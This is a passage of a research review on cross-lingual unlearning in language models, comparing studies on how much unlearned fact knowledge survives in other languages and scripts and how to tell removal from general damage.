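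| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% | 18% | 75% |

The source-language figures are high by design, since every run had to reach about 95% removal there. The other columns show the remaining access in other languages that a developer who had reached that target would have missed. SimNPO averaged 82% removal, but fewer than a third of the other languages reached 90%, and about half the access remained in the worst one. RMU matched the reference model almost exactly in the source language but left three-quarters of the access in the worst language. Most of the worst languages are low-resource, though Russian and Chinese are often among them.

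Gradient difference removed the most, but its average of 111% is a sign of over-suppression, so some of its advantage may come from damage to the other languages rather than from forgetting.

Complete removal was rare. Skow and colleagues looked for the worst language in each of 70 runs per method. In 12 of the 70 gradient difference runs, and in none of the SimNPO or RMU runs, no language with enough access to measure stayed above the reference model. The criterion is strict, since even a tiny excess over the reference model counts as remaining access.

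### Why changing only the question leaks less

After SimNPO, models retained about twice as much access to a fact when both the question and the answer were in another language as when only the question was. After RMU, they retained about four times as much. This is probably because the forget examples contain answers only in the source language. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn Carmen Montenegro's genre in English. If someone asks in Hindi and wants the answer in English, the model has to produce the same English words that unlearning suppressed, even though the Hindi question was not in the forget set. If the answer should be in Hindi too, the model needs words that no forget example contained.

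RMU may show the largest difference because it disturbs the model's activations when the model processes text like the forget examples. An English answer resembles those examples, and the test feeds it to the model token by token. A Hindi question with a Hindi answer resembles them only in meaning.

Skow and colleagues also compared how much access each language gained from teaching with how much it lost in unlearning. When only the question was in another language, the languages that gained most were nearly always the ones that lost most, with median rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.99. When the answer changed language too, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.90 and were lowest for RMU. Some correlation is automatic in both cases, because the gain and the loss are both calculated from the taught model's score.

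An experiment by Xiang and colleagues supports the idea that models retrieve a fact and express it in separate steps. They asked models questions in one language and told them to reply in the language in which the fact was learned. The answers were much better than when the models replied in the language of the question, so the models had evidently retrieved the fact but could not express it in that language. This also helps explain how unlearning in a language that a model handles poorly can affect one that it handles well, since questions in both can reach the same internal representation.

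Still, questions in other languages are not necessarily harmless just because a smaller share of access remains, since that share is of a much larger initial gain. Teaching produced an average gain of 0.47 when only the question changed language and 0.09 when the answer did too. In the second case, only about half of the other languages had enough access to measure, so the average gain among them was probably no more than 0.17. After RMU, the remaining probability is about 0.04 (9% of 0.47) when only the question changes language and 0.06 (36% of 0.17) when the answer does too. After SimNPO, the figures are 0.04 and 0.03. These estimates are rough because the gains are relative to the untrained base model, not the reference model. But they suggest that the two kinds of route leave similar amounts of probability, although the percentages differ by a factor of two to four.

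A model can keep half of its access to an unlearned fact in another language and still rarely retrieve the fact in that language, because it could rarely do so even before unlearning.

### A test that found almost no leakage

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (August 2026) reported a leak rate of only 2.95%. They taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct about the TOFU authors, then made it unlearn two of them. They compared four unlearning methods: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and alternate preference optimization (AltPO), which penalises the true answer and rewards plausible alternatives. They translated the 40 questions about these two authors into seven languages and dropped one Japanese translation that failed a quality check, leaving 279 questions per method and 1,116 answers in total. They counted an answer as a leak if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3.

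Only 33 answers passed that threshold. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, 2.5 to 5% in French and 2.5% in Chinese. It was zero for every method in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

The study did not ask the taught model the translated questions before unlearning, so these figures do not show that unlearning removed the facts in other languages. Skow and colleagues' results for the same Llama model suggest that it could have answered few of those questions even before unlearning. Averaged over the languages in which the models learned the facts, only 30% of the other languages had enough access to measure in Llama, compared with about 65% in Aya and Qwen. When Llama learned the facts in English, the probability of the right answer rose by only 0.04 on average in the other languages.

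Llama's access was also uneven. Spanish, French and German were among the ten languages that gained most from teaching in other languages, with average gains of 0.17 to 0.18. Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese were not, so their gains were below 0.12. This roughly matches the order of the leak rates. It doesn't seem to be a matter of understanding the questions. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, Llama scored 58% in Arabic and 61% in Japanese, but only 51% in German. (Those scores are rough, since the same test put the model below chance in Portuguese.)

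The zeros may also come from the scoring software. ROUGE-L first splits each text into words, and the standard tool for this was built for English. According to a reply in the forum thread *Which tokenizer does "rouge" metric uses under the hood?*, the ROUGE tool from Hugging Face, a widely used machine learning software provider, uses Google's version with its default settings. In another thread, *ROUGE score problem*, a user whose scores were all zero learned that the default keeps only the letters a to z and digits. This deletes all Arabic script, so a perfect answer in Arabic scores zero. The same would happen to answers in Hindi, Japanese and Chinese.

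Gupta and colleagues do not state how they split the text. If they used the default, a model that had forgotten nothing could also have scored zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The one Chinese answer per method that passed the threshold would have passed only because it contained Latin letters or digits, perhaps in a name or in a reply written in English. Farashah and colleagues also had doubts about ROUGE, and left it out of their multilingual TOFU tests because they judged it poorly suited to languages with complex word forms, such as Arabic and Farsi.

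Even the German answers may be scored wrongly, because the study does not specify whether they were compared with English or translated references. One of the unlearned authors is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If the references were English, the correct answer "Sein Vater war Florist und seine Mutter Spieleentwicklerin" would share one word with the reference and score 0.08, so it would count as forgotten. A wrong answer can also pass. The English reference for his birthplace is "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait", and "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti wurde in Paris geboren" scores 0.56 against it, mostly because it repeats his name.

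The leak rates were also nearly identical for all four methods. In each case, four of the 40 German answers passed. This similarity would be easier to explain if the scores depended mainly on the questions and on how many names the answers contained than if they measured what each method had left behind. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the 0.3 threshold against human judgements.

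Facts about the same author leaked in Farashah and colleagues' experiment. After they used gradient difference to unlearn these facts in English, their Aya-Expanse 8B model answered an English question about his awards with an invented "Pearl of the Persia award", but correctly named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French. However, this model had learned the facts in ten languages in parallel, including French, so far more could leak than in Gupta and colleagues' model.

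The low leak rate and the Tensor results are therefore compatible. Gupta and colleagues counted answers that looked right, whereas Skow and colleagues measured the share of the original access that remained. Suppose a taught model can answer two of 40 questions in Hindi before unlearning and only one afterward. The leak rate is then 2.5%, but half the original access remains.

If a small model learned a fact only in English, the chance of retrieving it in Hindi may be low, but mostly because the fact never transferred to Hindi. The risk is much greater when a model has learned the fact in several languages. When Skow and colleagues taught a model facts in six languages in parallel and unlearned them only in English, 55% of the generated answers still disclosed the fact in full.

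### Knowledge from pretraining

All the leakage figures above come from facts that researchers planted by fine-tuning. Few studies test knowledge that a model acquired in pretraining, and even a benchmark based on real events may not. For *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around real topics, but they chose events that took place after the release of their model, Llama-3.1-8B, and then taught them to it. This gives them a reference model but leaves pretraining knowledge untested.

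*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives an early example of leakage from pretraining. When questioned in Russian, a model that had supposedly unlearned the Harry Potter novels readily identified Harry Potter and Dumbledore, and described Severus Snape as a teacher at a school of magic. This shows that such knowledge can survive, but a handful of examples is too few to estimate a leak rate. Harry Potter is also an unusually hard case for unlearning, since he must appear in a great many of the model's training texts, probably in many languages.

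Two other tests point the other way. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) used a method called TRU to unlearn hazardous biology knowledge, then tested the model on WMDP questions that GPT-4 had translated into Spanish and Russian. It concluded that the unlearning carried over to the translations, because the model still recognised which questions fell within the forbidden topic. But as with trained refusals, a model can recognise a question as forbidden and still know the answer.

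Farashah and colleagues tested stereotypes about nationalities that Aya-Expanse 8B had learned in pretraining. Each multiple-choice question included a stereotyped answer and the option "Unknown". Unlearning in English substantially reduced the stereotyped answers in all ten languages, but in the same study, unlearning facts about TOFU's fictional authors mostly affected the language used for unlearning.

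The difference may be due to the training objective. For the stereotypes, Farashah and colleagues rewarded the model for choosing "Unknown". Unless they also penalised changes in its answers to general questions, it also began giving neutral answers to unrelated questions. This suggests that the model partly learned a habit of choosing the neutral option, which could transfer between languages more easily than the loss of a particular fact. The model was also more biased in some languages than in others before unlearning, which makes the reductions hard to compare.

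Choi and colleagues, who also worked with models straight from pretraining, found that unlearning in one language did not necessarily carry over to others. But a reference model for any of these tests would have to be pretrained from scratch without the material to be unlearned. Until someone does that, even on a small scale, no one will have measured how much pretraining knowledge remains accessible after unlearning.

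## Which languages keep the fact, and are they the low-resource ones?

Low-resource languages do not reliably keep more of a fact after unlearning than high-resource ones. Where studies allow a fair comparison, they leak at most slightly more, and high-resource languages such as Russian, Chinese and English often leak the most. A language's script predicts leakage better than its resource level does. Unlearning in English tends to carry over to languages that use the Latin alphabet, but not to many that use other scripts.

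The common view that low-resource languages leak most comes partly from Lu and Koehn's false-news experiment, where unlearning in English was usually less effective in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Farashah and colleagues object that this work explains the differences mainly by resource level and neglects the similarity between languages.

### Languages that never acquired the fact

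The common view is hard to test because facts spread poorly to low-resource languages. A language may show no leakage after unlearning only because the model never had access to the fact in that language. Skow and colleagues ranked languages by how much a model's access to facts in each one improved after it learned those facts in a different language. When both the question and the answer had to be in the new language, none of the top ten languages was low-resource for any of the three models.

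Residual access corrects for this, but it is unreliable for languages in which the model barely learned the fact, because they can rank highest or lowest by chance. The cleanest test is to teach the model the same facts in every language being compared, so that recall is strong in all of them before unlearning.

### Is it script or language family?

Xiang and colleagues can separate script from language family because German shares both with English, Turkish only the script, Russian only the family, and Chinese neither. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the TOFU facts in one language, then unlearned two authors in one of the five languages by training the model to prefer a refusal to the true answer. They repeated each run with five random choices of authors. An entailment model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and human raters agreed with it 85% (Russian) to 93% (Chinese) of the time.

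The combinations of learning language, source language and question language give 125 results. The table below shows the 25 in which the question is in the learning language, where scores before unlearning were highest. Each figure is the change in points, with the score before unlearning in brackets.

| Source language | Taught in English (93) | Taught in Chinese (82) | Taught in German (90) | Taught in Russian (95) | Taught in Turkish (99) |
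|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90 | 0 | −41 | −10 | −55 |
| Chinese | −7 | −77 | −3 | −6 | −17 |
| German | −17 | +2 | −86 | −11 | −29 |
| Russian | −13 | +2 | −10 | −90 | −16 |
| Turkish | −16 | +6 | −8 | −3 | −95 |

When the model learned the facts in English, unlearning them in English lowered its score of 93 by 90 points. Unlearning them in German lowered it by only 17, even though German is as close to English as any language in the study.

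A model taught in Turkish scored 99 in Turkish and only 11 in English, yet unlearning in English still lowered the Turkish score by 55 points. This fits the idea that questions in both languages reach the same internal representation, which Xiang and colleagues later tested by examining the model's internal activity. They also found that forgetting spread more readily between two languages if the model answered questions in one much better when told to reply in the other (a correlation of 0.50).

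A simpler mechanism, the spelling of names, may also contribute. The forget examples teach the model to refuse questions about a particular author, whose name is probably spelled much the same in Turkish as in English. Russian and Chinese translations usually write names in their own script. If the refusal depends partly on the name's spelling, it would carry over to Turkish and German but not to Chinese, which is roughly the pattern in the top row.

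Xiang and colleagues conclude that script and language family both matter and that transfer is strongest when two languages share both. Their evidence is much better for script than for family. Unlearning in English removed more from Turkish than from German, although German is more closely related to English. It lowered the Russian score by 10 points and did not lower the Chinese score, but the margin of error for Chinese was 7 points.

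They also taught Qwen the facts in all five languages together, which removes the problem of languages that never acquired them:

| Source language | English (95) | Chinese (100) | German (95) | Russian (97) | Turkish (92) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −88 | −8 | −45 | −19 | −49 |
| Chinese | −11 | −90 | −13 | −18 | −13 |
| German | −39 | −8 | −84 | −21 | −28 |
| Russian | −13 | −7 | −13 | −85 | −11 |
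| Turkish | −32 | −5 | −30 | −11 | −87 |

Here the losses split completely by script. After unlearning in one of the three Latin-script languages, each of the other two lost between 28 and 49 points. Between languages in different scripts, the loss was never more than 21 points. Language family had little visible effect. Russian lost 19 points after unlearning in English, 21 after German and 18 after Chinese, with margins of about 10 points.

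These results count against the claim about low-resource languages. Xiang and colleagues class English and Chinese as having high coverage in pretraining and Turkish as having lower coverage. After unlearning in English, the score in Chinese fell from 100 to 92, while the score in Turkish fell from 92 to 43.

Gemma2-9B showed a similar order, though facts spread much further between its languages. After learning them in English, it scored 86 in German, 47 in Russian, 31 in Turkish and 12 in Chinese, and unlearning in English removed most of the score in every language except Chinese. When Gemma learned the facts in all five languages, unlearning in English cut the score by 76 of 82 points in Turkish, 70 of 97 in German, 39 of 97 in Russian and 11 of 90 in Chinese. Each Gemma result comes from a single run, and some are erratic. In one case, unlearning in German raised the Chinese score from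 12 to 32, so differences of that size may be noise.

### Ten languages with the same starting point

Farashah and colleagues taught Aya-Expanse 8B the TOFU facts in ten languages in parallel and then unlearned two authors in one language at a time. They grouped the languages by a standard resource scale on which 5 is the highest class. Their published averages are enough to calculate residual access. These are the figures after unlearning in English with gradient difference:

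| Language | Resource class | Script | Answer probability after unlearning | Residual access (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 5 | Latin | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Indonesian | 3 | Latin | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Korean | 4 | Korean | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Russian | 4 | Cyrillic | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Japanese | 5 | Japanese | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Hebrew | 3 | Hebrew | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Arabic | 5 | Arabic | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Farsi | 4 | Arabic | 0.65 | 0.68 |
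| Hindi | 3 | Devanagari | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Resource class explains little here. Indonesian and Hindi are in the same class, yet Hindi kept more than three times as much. The average R is 0.46 in class 5, 0.46 in class 4 and 0.56 in class 3, and Hindi alone accounts for the difference. French and Indonesian, the only languages besides English written in the Latin alphabet, kept the least, as one would expect from the results for Qwen. Korean is an exception, because it shares neither script nor family with English but lost about as much as Indonesian.

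None of these languages is below class 3, so the experiment can't show what happens in a language with very little training text.

Farashah and colleagues tested how well three measures of distance between languages, taken from the URIEL database, predicted how much of the fact survived. Syntactic distance, which reflects differences in grammar such as word order, was the best predictor (correlations of 0.35 to 0.40, depending on the unlearning method), with less forgetting passing between languages that differed more. Distance between the languages' inventories of speech sounds came second (0.22 to 0.30), and phonological distance came last (0.12 to 0.17).

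The strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 12 to 16% of the variation. The reported p-values are also too low if they were calculated as though the 90 language pairs were independent, because each language appears in 18 of them. The three measures did not include script, and French is close to English in both script and syntax, so some of the apparent effect of syntax may be an effect of script, or the reverse.

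The pattern was similar for all three methods tested. Results for gradient difference correlated at 0.92 with those for a variant that adds a penalty for drifting from the original model, and at 0.91 with those for NPO. Tests in the source language itself may inflate these correlations, because every method has a strong effect there.

When Farashah and colleagues unlearned stereotypes about nationalities in each language in turn, a high-resource language, Japanese, again changed most. It shifted greatly towards "Unknown" with almost every source language. The model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary Japanese text, so some of this shift may come from damage to its Japanese.

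### The worst languages in the broadest test

The Cross-Lingual Unlearning Tensor covers far more low-resource languages than any other study. For each unlearned model, Skow and colleagues identified the language with the highest residual access when both question and answer were in that language. They left out languages in which the taught model had acquired too little to measure. This table shows the languages that came out worst most often, among 70 models per method:

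| Method | Most frequent worst languages (number of models) |
|---|---|
| SimNPO | Kannada (5), North Levantine Arabic (4), Kamba (4), Galician, Gujarati, Russian and Simplified Chinese (3 each) |
| Gradient difference | North Levantine Arabic, Russian and Simplified Chinese (4 each), Wolof (3), six others including English (2 each) |
| RMU | Russian (27), English (10), Arabic (6), Ta'izzi-Adeni Arabic and Simplified Chinese (4 each) |

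Most of the worst languages are low-resource, but so are 58% of all the languages in the benchmark, so one would expect a majority even if resource level made no difference. The fair comparison is with the share of low-resource languages among those that had enough access to measure, which Skow and colleagues don't report. Weakly acquired languages are also more likely to rank worst by chance, since their R is noisy and the ranking selects the highest value.

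Russian was worst in 27 of the 70 RMU models, including 15 of the 26 based on Llama, which is too often to be explained by chance. English was worst in ten, eight of them based on Llama. If Arabic and Chinese are counted too, a high-resource language was worst in at least 47 of the 70. The English cases matter especially in practice, because a developer who removes a fact in, say, Thai may leave it most accessible in the language that users are most likely to try. Skow and colleagues don't explain why Russian does so badly under RMU. The ranking under SimNPO is very different for the same taught models, so the language alone can't be the cause.

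A smaller experiment by Skow and colleagues gives the claim its best support. They taught the same three models facts in six languages in parallel, using three different sets of languages, and then unlearned in one language with SimNPO. The table shows the residual access in the other five languages, averaged over all six choices of source language:

| Set of languages | Aya | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
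| Latin script: English, German, Indonesian, Swahili, Turkish, Vietnamese | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Mixed scripts: English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Chinese | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Low-resource: English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali, Swahili | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The low-resource set kept the most in every model, but its lead over the mixed-script set was only 0.01 to 0.06, with a single run per source language. By the benchmark's own classification, Nepali is the only low-resource language in the "low-resource" set, and Arabic and Hindi are high-resource. The Latin-script set kept the least in every model, though by a much smaller difference than in Xiang and colleagues' results.

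In μ²-Bench, Hwang and colleagues found no general trend by resource level or script. Script therefore seems to influence leakage strongly in some models and setups without reliably predicting which languages will leak.

### Forgetting is not symmetrical

How much survives also depends on the direction. In the first table above, unlearning in English lowered Turkish by 55 points, but unlearning in Turkish lowered English by only 16. Averaged over the four other learning languages, unlearning in English removed about 27 points, German 14, Russian 9, Chinese 8 and Turkish 5.

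Xiang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining. On their account, a model's shared representation of meaning is biased towards the languages most common in its training data, so unlearning in one of those languages affects the others. This fits the results for English, but it implies that Chinese should also be a strong source, and in these averages Chinese was a weaker source than German.

Skow and colleagues also found an advantage for English but not for other high-resource languages. In their six-language experiment, English was the best single source language in eight of the nine combinations of model and language set. The exception was Aya with the Latin-script set, where Indonesian did best. Japanese was the worst source in the mixed set for all three models, leaving 91 to 94% of the access in the other languages. Even English usually left 64 to 77%.

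Farashah and colleagues report some opposite cases, in which unlearning in another language affected English more than unlearning in English affected that language. With the variant of gradient difference that penalises drift, unlearning in English left the Russian answers at 38% of their original probability, while unlearning in Russian left the English answers at 20%. The gap was smaller with plain gradient difference (50% for Russian and 46% for English), and there was almost no gap with NPO (84% and 85%).

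The gap may arise because the Russian run damaged the model more, so more of its effect reached English. All runs made the same number of passes over the data, regardless of their results. With the penalised variant, the probability of the Russian answers that the model was supposed to keep fell from 0.93 to 0.53 in the Russian run. The probability of the corresponding English answers fell only from 0.98 to 0.76 in the English run.

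Single examples are an even weaker basis for claims about direction. Farashah and colleagues illustrate asymmetry with a question about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's awards. The model could still answer it in French after unlearning in English, but could answer it in neither language after unlearning in French. Over all the forget questions, the same method showed the opposite asymmetry. Unlearning in English left French at 25% of its original probability, and unlearning in French left English at 33%.

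### The same language in two scripts

Languages that differ in script usually differ in many other ways. Hindi allows a cleaner test of the effect of script, because one can write the same sentence in Devanagari, its usual script, or in Latin letters (romanised).

In Skow and colleagues' example about Kalkidan Abera's genre, only the script of the question changed. Unlearning with romanised questions left the fact almost fully accessible in Devanagari. Across 16 runs with two model families, two methods and 318 facts, unlearning suppressed answers far more when the test questions used the same script as the forget questions. The difference was equivalent to a factor of about 400 in probability with SimNPO, and it was larger with RMU. It also held when the forget questions were in Devanagari and the test questions were romanised.

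Lizzo and Heck romanised the whole Hindi dataset, answers included, and found that this helped forgetting to travel between Hindi and English. They used a method called UNLEARN, which removes selected directions from the model's weights. The figures below are p-values from TOFU's forgetting test, where anything above 0.1 is a pass:

| Unlearned in | Tested in | Llama 3 | Llama 4 | Aya-23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
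| English | Hindi, Devanagari | 0.040 | 0.085 | 0.040 |
| English | Hindi, romanised | 0.174 | 0.095 | 0.149 |
| Hindi, Devanagari | English | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Hindi, romanised | English | 0.112 | 0.159 | 0.134 |

After unlearning in English, Llama 3 and Aya-23 failed the test in Hindi written in Devanagari but passed it in romanised Hindi. Llama 4 failed in both scripts, with scores close to the threshold. Unlearning in romanised Hindi carried over to English in all three models, while unlearning in Devanagari did so in none. Aya-23 showed the same contrast for Chinese after unlearning in English, scoring 0.046 in characters and 0.153 in pinyin, the standard romanisation of Chinese.

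Romanisation helps forgetting spread in one study and confines it in the other because the studies compare different pairs of texts. Lizzo and Heck compared Hindi with English, and romanising Hindi makes it look more like English because the two then share more pieces of words. Skow and colleagues compared two written forms of Hindi, which have the same meaning but share hardly any characters. In both cases, forgetting spreads more easily between texts that look alike.

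How the model learned the fact probably also matters. Before unlearning, Skow and colleagues' model gave the right answer a probability of 0.984 for the Devanagari question and 0.538 for the romanised one, which suggests that it had learned the fact from questions in Devanagari. If so, unlearning targeted a secondary way of reaching the fact and left the main one intact. This would also explain why so much survived when only the question changed. In the main benchmark, where the forget questions were in the learning language, less than 10% survived on average when only the question language changed.

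Results conflict on whether unlearning transfers between scripts. When Lizzo and Heck unlearned in romanised Hindi and tested in Devanagari, Llama 3 and Aya-23 both passed, with 0.153 and 0.178. (For Llama 4 they report both 0.285 and 0.085.) Skow and colleagues found almost no transfer in a similar test, which should have been easier because the answers stayed in the same script. Lizzo and Heck's test may be too lenient, since a pass means only that it found no clear difference from the reference model over the whole set of answers. The unlearning method may also be responsible, because UNLEARN edits the weights directly, whereas SimNPO and RMU fine-tune the model on the forget examples.

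## When forgetting reaches other languages, is the fact removed or the language damaged?

Either can happen, and many experiments seem to produce both. In the benchmark that tests this most directly, unlearned models did worse on the target facts in other languages than a model that had never learned them. But they also lost about half or more of their score on similar facts that they should have kept. When researchers unlearned only a few facts, forgetting sometimes reached other languages with almost no such loss.

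A test that checks only for the correct answer would count both made-up answers and garbled text as forgetting. Farashah and colleagues asked their model about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's awards. After unlearning in English, it produced a made-up prize, as a model that had never learned the answer might. After unlearning in French, it answered the French question by repeating "Mahfouz Kaité" over and over, and the English question with a garbled "Kaitan Mahfouz Award".

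Telling them apart takes two comparisons, one with the reference model and one with related facts that the model should still know:

| Score on the target facts | Score on facts to keep | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the reference model | Unchanged | Removal |
| Below the reference model | Unchanged | Over-suppression |
| At or below the reference model | Much lower | Damage, possibly with removal as well |

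### A test with matched facts

*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* introduced the CLLPU benchmark, which allows both comparisons. Shao and colleagues started with 80 pairs of recent Wikipedia topics, each made up of a target to unlearn and a neighbour that the model should keep. For example, Hurricane Helene can be paired with Hurricane Milton, another Atlantic storm of the same season. Within each pair they matched facts of the same type, which gave 800 pairs of target and neighbouring facts.

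Each fact has one main question and three rewordings, in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Spanish, Swahili and Thai. Another 800 facts that the model never trains on bring the total to 72,000 question-answer pairs.

They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the facts in all ten languages in parallel, then unlearned them in one language at a time. The six methods were gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, and BalDRO versions of NPO and SimNPO. The BalDRO versions give more weight to the forget examples that the model still recalls best. All methods except gradient ascent also trained on the neighbouring facts, but only in the source language.

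The benchmark contains two tests. In the common-goal test, with 500 of the pairs, the target facts should disappear in every language. In the language-conditioned test, with the other 300, they should disappear only in the source language. These are the ROUGE-L scores for the common-goal test, averaged over the ten source languages:

| Model | Target facts, source language | Target facts, other languages | Neighbouring facts, source language | Neighbouring facts, other languages |
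|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught model | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| Reference model | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.020 | 0.047 |
| Gradient difference | 0.074 | 0.144 | 0.231 | 0.214 |
| NPO | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.739 | 0.391 |
| SimNPO | 0.147 | 0.164 | 0.779 | 0.433 |
| BalDRO-NPO | 0.072 | 0.090 | 0.742 | 0.355 |
| BalDRO-SimNPO | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.778 | 0.412 |

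(Five of the ten languages don't use the Latin alphabet, so the taught model could not have averaged 0.77 if the scoring software had deleted other scripts.)

### Is the forgetting incomplete?

Shao and colleagues conclude that forgetting transfers to other languages but remains incomplete. They infer this from the target facts' scores, which are higher in other languages than in the source language for every method in the table.

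The reference model scores 0.208 on facts it never learned, since ROUGE-L gives some credit to wrong answers. All six methods score below that in other languages. NPO scores 0.111, which gives a residual access of about −0.17 if calculated from ROUGE-L instead of answer probability. All six also score below the reference model on exact match and sentence-embedding similarity. The gap between 0.081 in the source language and 0.111 elsewhere therefore shows that over-suppression is weaker in other languages, but it isn't evidence that any of the fact is left.

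Even that gap mostly disappears when English is the source language. Shao and colleagues scored those runs with a judge model. After NPO, the target facts scored 0.038 both in English and in the other nine languages, where the reference model scored 0.130. After SimNPO, they scored 0.102 in English and 0.091 elsewhere.

The averages don't prove that forgetting was complete, either. Gradient ascent in English or Japanese reduced scores on the target facts to almost zero in all ten languages, but gradient ascent in Arabic left an average score of 0.221 in the other nine. Single pairs of languages vary even more. With gradient difference, the target facts scored 0.519 in English after unlearning in Bengali, but 0.009 in Bengali after unlearning in English. Shao and colleagues don't specify in their discussion which test this pair belongs to. A score of 0.519 would be serious leakage in the common-goal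 test, with more than half the original access left, judging by the average reference score, but it would be one of the better results in the language-conditioned test, where the fact is supposed to remain available in English.

Shao and colleagues chose checkpoints in a way that encourages over-suppression. They looked for low scores on target facts and high scores on neighbouring ones in the source language, so a run that scored far below the reference model on the target facts counted as a success. Skow and colleagues avoid this by stopping every run when its source-language scores are near the reference model's, but gradient difference still over-suppressed facts in other languages.

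Over-suppression can reveal what a developer removed. Shao and colleagues tested this with membership inference, which uses a model's answer probabilities to infer which facts it was trained on. They measured how often a target fact had a more probable answer than a similar fact the model had never seen, so 0.50 means the two kinds of fact are indistinguishable. The taught model scored 0.97 and the reference model 0.46, but after NPO the score in the source language was 0.20. In four out of five comparisons, the unlearned answer was less probable than the unseen one. An attacker can therefore look for answers that are suspiciously improbable. Gradient ascent scored an apparently ideal 0.50, presumably because it had ruined all the answers alike.

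A refusal can have the same effect. In *FAME*, Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) taught small Llama models facts about 1,000 invented actors and directors. When asked for one person's birth date, the reference model made up a date, as one would expect of a model that never learned it. A model trained to refuse replied that it wasn't well versed in the subject, which Savelli and colleagues call a telltale sign that it had seen the fact before.

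### Facts the model should have kept

In CLLPU, the neighbouring facts are nearly intact in the source language after NPO, at 0.739, but fall to 0.391 in the other nine languages. Over-suppression alone would leave these facts intact, so it is not the only problem.

The contrast arises because the retain term protects answers about Hurricane Milton only in the source language. Choosing checkpoints by their source-language scores doesn't help, since the damage occurs in other languages. A developer who checked only the source language would think NPO had worked almost perfectly.

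The neighbouring facts also give a rough idea of how much of the forgetting was specific to the targets. After NPO, scores in other languages fell by 0.65 for the target facts and by 0.37 for their neighbours. If the neighbours' fall was all general damage and the targets suffered the same amount, that damage would account for more than half of the targets' fall. This probably overestimates general damage, because each neighbour closely resembles a target and the forgetting may have spread from target to neighbour.

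Much of the neighbours' loss is probably real, although answers in the wrong language could explain some of it, since ROUGE-L gives them little or no credit. The similarity score also fell, even though it uses multilingual embeddings, which should recognise a correct answer in another language. For neighbouring facts in other languages, it dropped from 0.87 to 0.70 after NPO. For comparison, the answer to the matching target question would score about 0.49.

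Xiang and colleagues found far more selective transfer. In their Qwen model taught in all five languages, unlearning two authors in English roughly halved the scores for those authors in German and Turkish, but the score for the other 198 authors fell by only 1 point in each. Scores for the retained facts never fell by more than 2 points in another language, whichever of the five languages was used for unlearning, so general damage can't explain the forgetting here.

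The size of the task probably explains much of the disagreement. Xiang and colleagues unlearned 40 questions and kept 3,960. In CLLPU's common-goal test, the model has to forget as many facts as it keeps, and each forgotten fact has a close counterpart among those kept. Xiang and colleagues also trained their model to give a refusal, which may disturb other answers less than only making the correct ones less likely. Their test included no such close counterparts, so it may have missed some local damage.

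But a small forget set doesn't guarantee selective forgetting. Farashah and colleagues also unlearned just two authors, and the losses on retained facts followed the same pattern across languages as the forgetting. NPO did the least damage in their experiment, but its forgetting also spread the least to other languages. Some of the apparent forgetting in French and Indonesian after unlearning in English may therefore have been damage.

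Unlearning can also damage a language in which forgetting fails. Lizzo and Heck measured each language's utility, an average of nine scores for what the model can still do. After they applied their UNLEARN method to Llama 3 in English, utility fell by 3% in English, 14% in Spanish and 31% in Hindi. In Aya-23 it fell by 8% in English and 46% in Chinese. Yet Hindi and Chinese, in their usual scripts, were the languages that failed the forgetting test in these runs. The damage may have contributed to these failures, since a model can also fail the test by over-suppression.

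### What general benchmarks miss

Researchers often check for side effects with a general test of ability, but such a test can miss the loss of particular facts. In CLLPU's language-conditioned test, gradient ascent lowered the model's average score on Belebele, a multilingual reading test, only from 0.809 to 0.787 across the ten languages. The same runs cut the score on neighbouring facts from 0.83 to 0.08 in the source language and from 0.80 to 0.16 in the others.

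Belebele asks the model questions about a passage it is given, so a model can do well without remembering the facts it was taught. The benchmark can also make a method look worse than its effect on neighbouring facts suggests. In the same test, NPO's Belebele score fell much further than gradient ascent's, to 0.637, but NPO kept the neighbouring facts at 0.76 in the source language. Choosing a method by Belebele alone would favour gradient ascent, which destroyed most of what the model should have kept.

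Savelli and colleagues had an even more misleading result with Llama-3.2-1B. They used gradient ascent to make the model unlearn some facts about each person while keeping others. The score for the facts it was meant to keep, measured by word overlap on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 79.1 to 4.5, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 0.276 to 0.290. Random guessing gives about 0.25, so the MMLU score had almost no room to fall.

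Testing how well a model predicts ordinary text can reveal broader damage if the test covers more than the source language. Farashah and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, in all ten of their languages. In four of their ten runs, perplexity rose most outside the source language. Unlearning in English or French raised it most in Indonesian, unlearning in Hindi raised it most in Farsi, and unlearning in Korean raised it most in Japanese. These absolute increases are hard to compare between languages because models split some languages into many more tokens than others.

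### Forgetting in one language only

In CLLPU's language-conditioned test, forgetting that spreads to other languages is a failure. Shao and colleagues assign each target topic to one language, and the model should forget the topic in that language but still answer questions about it in the other nine. In their example, the target is the opening ceremony of the 2024 Olympics, and the model should still remember the closing ceremony, a neighbouring topic, in every language.

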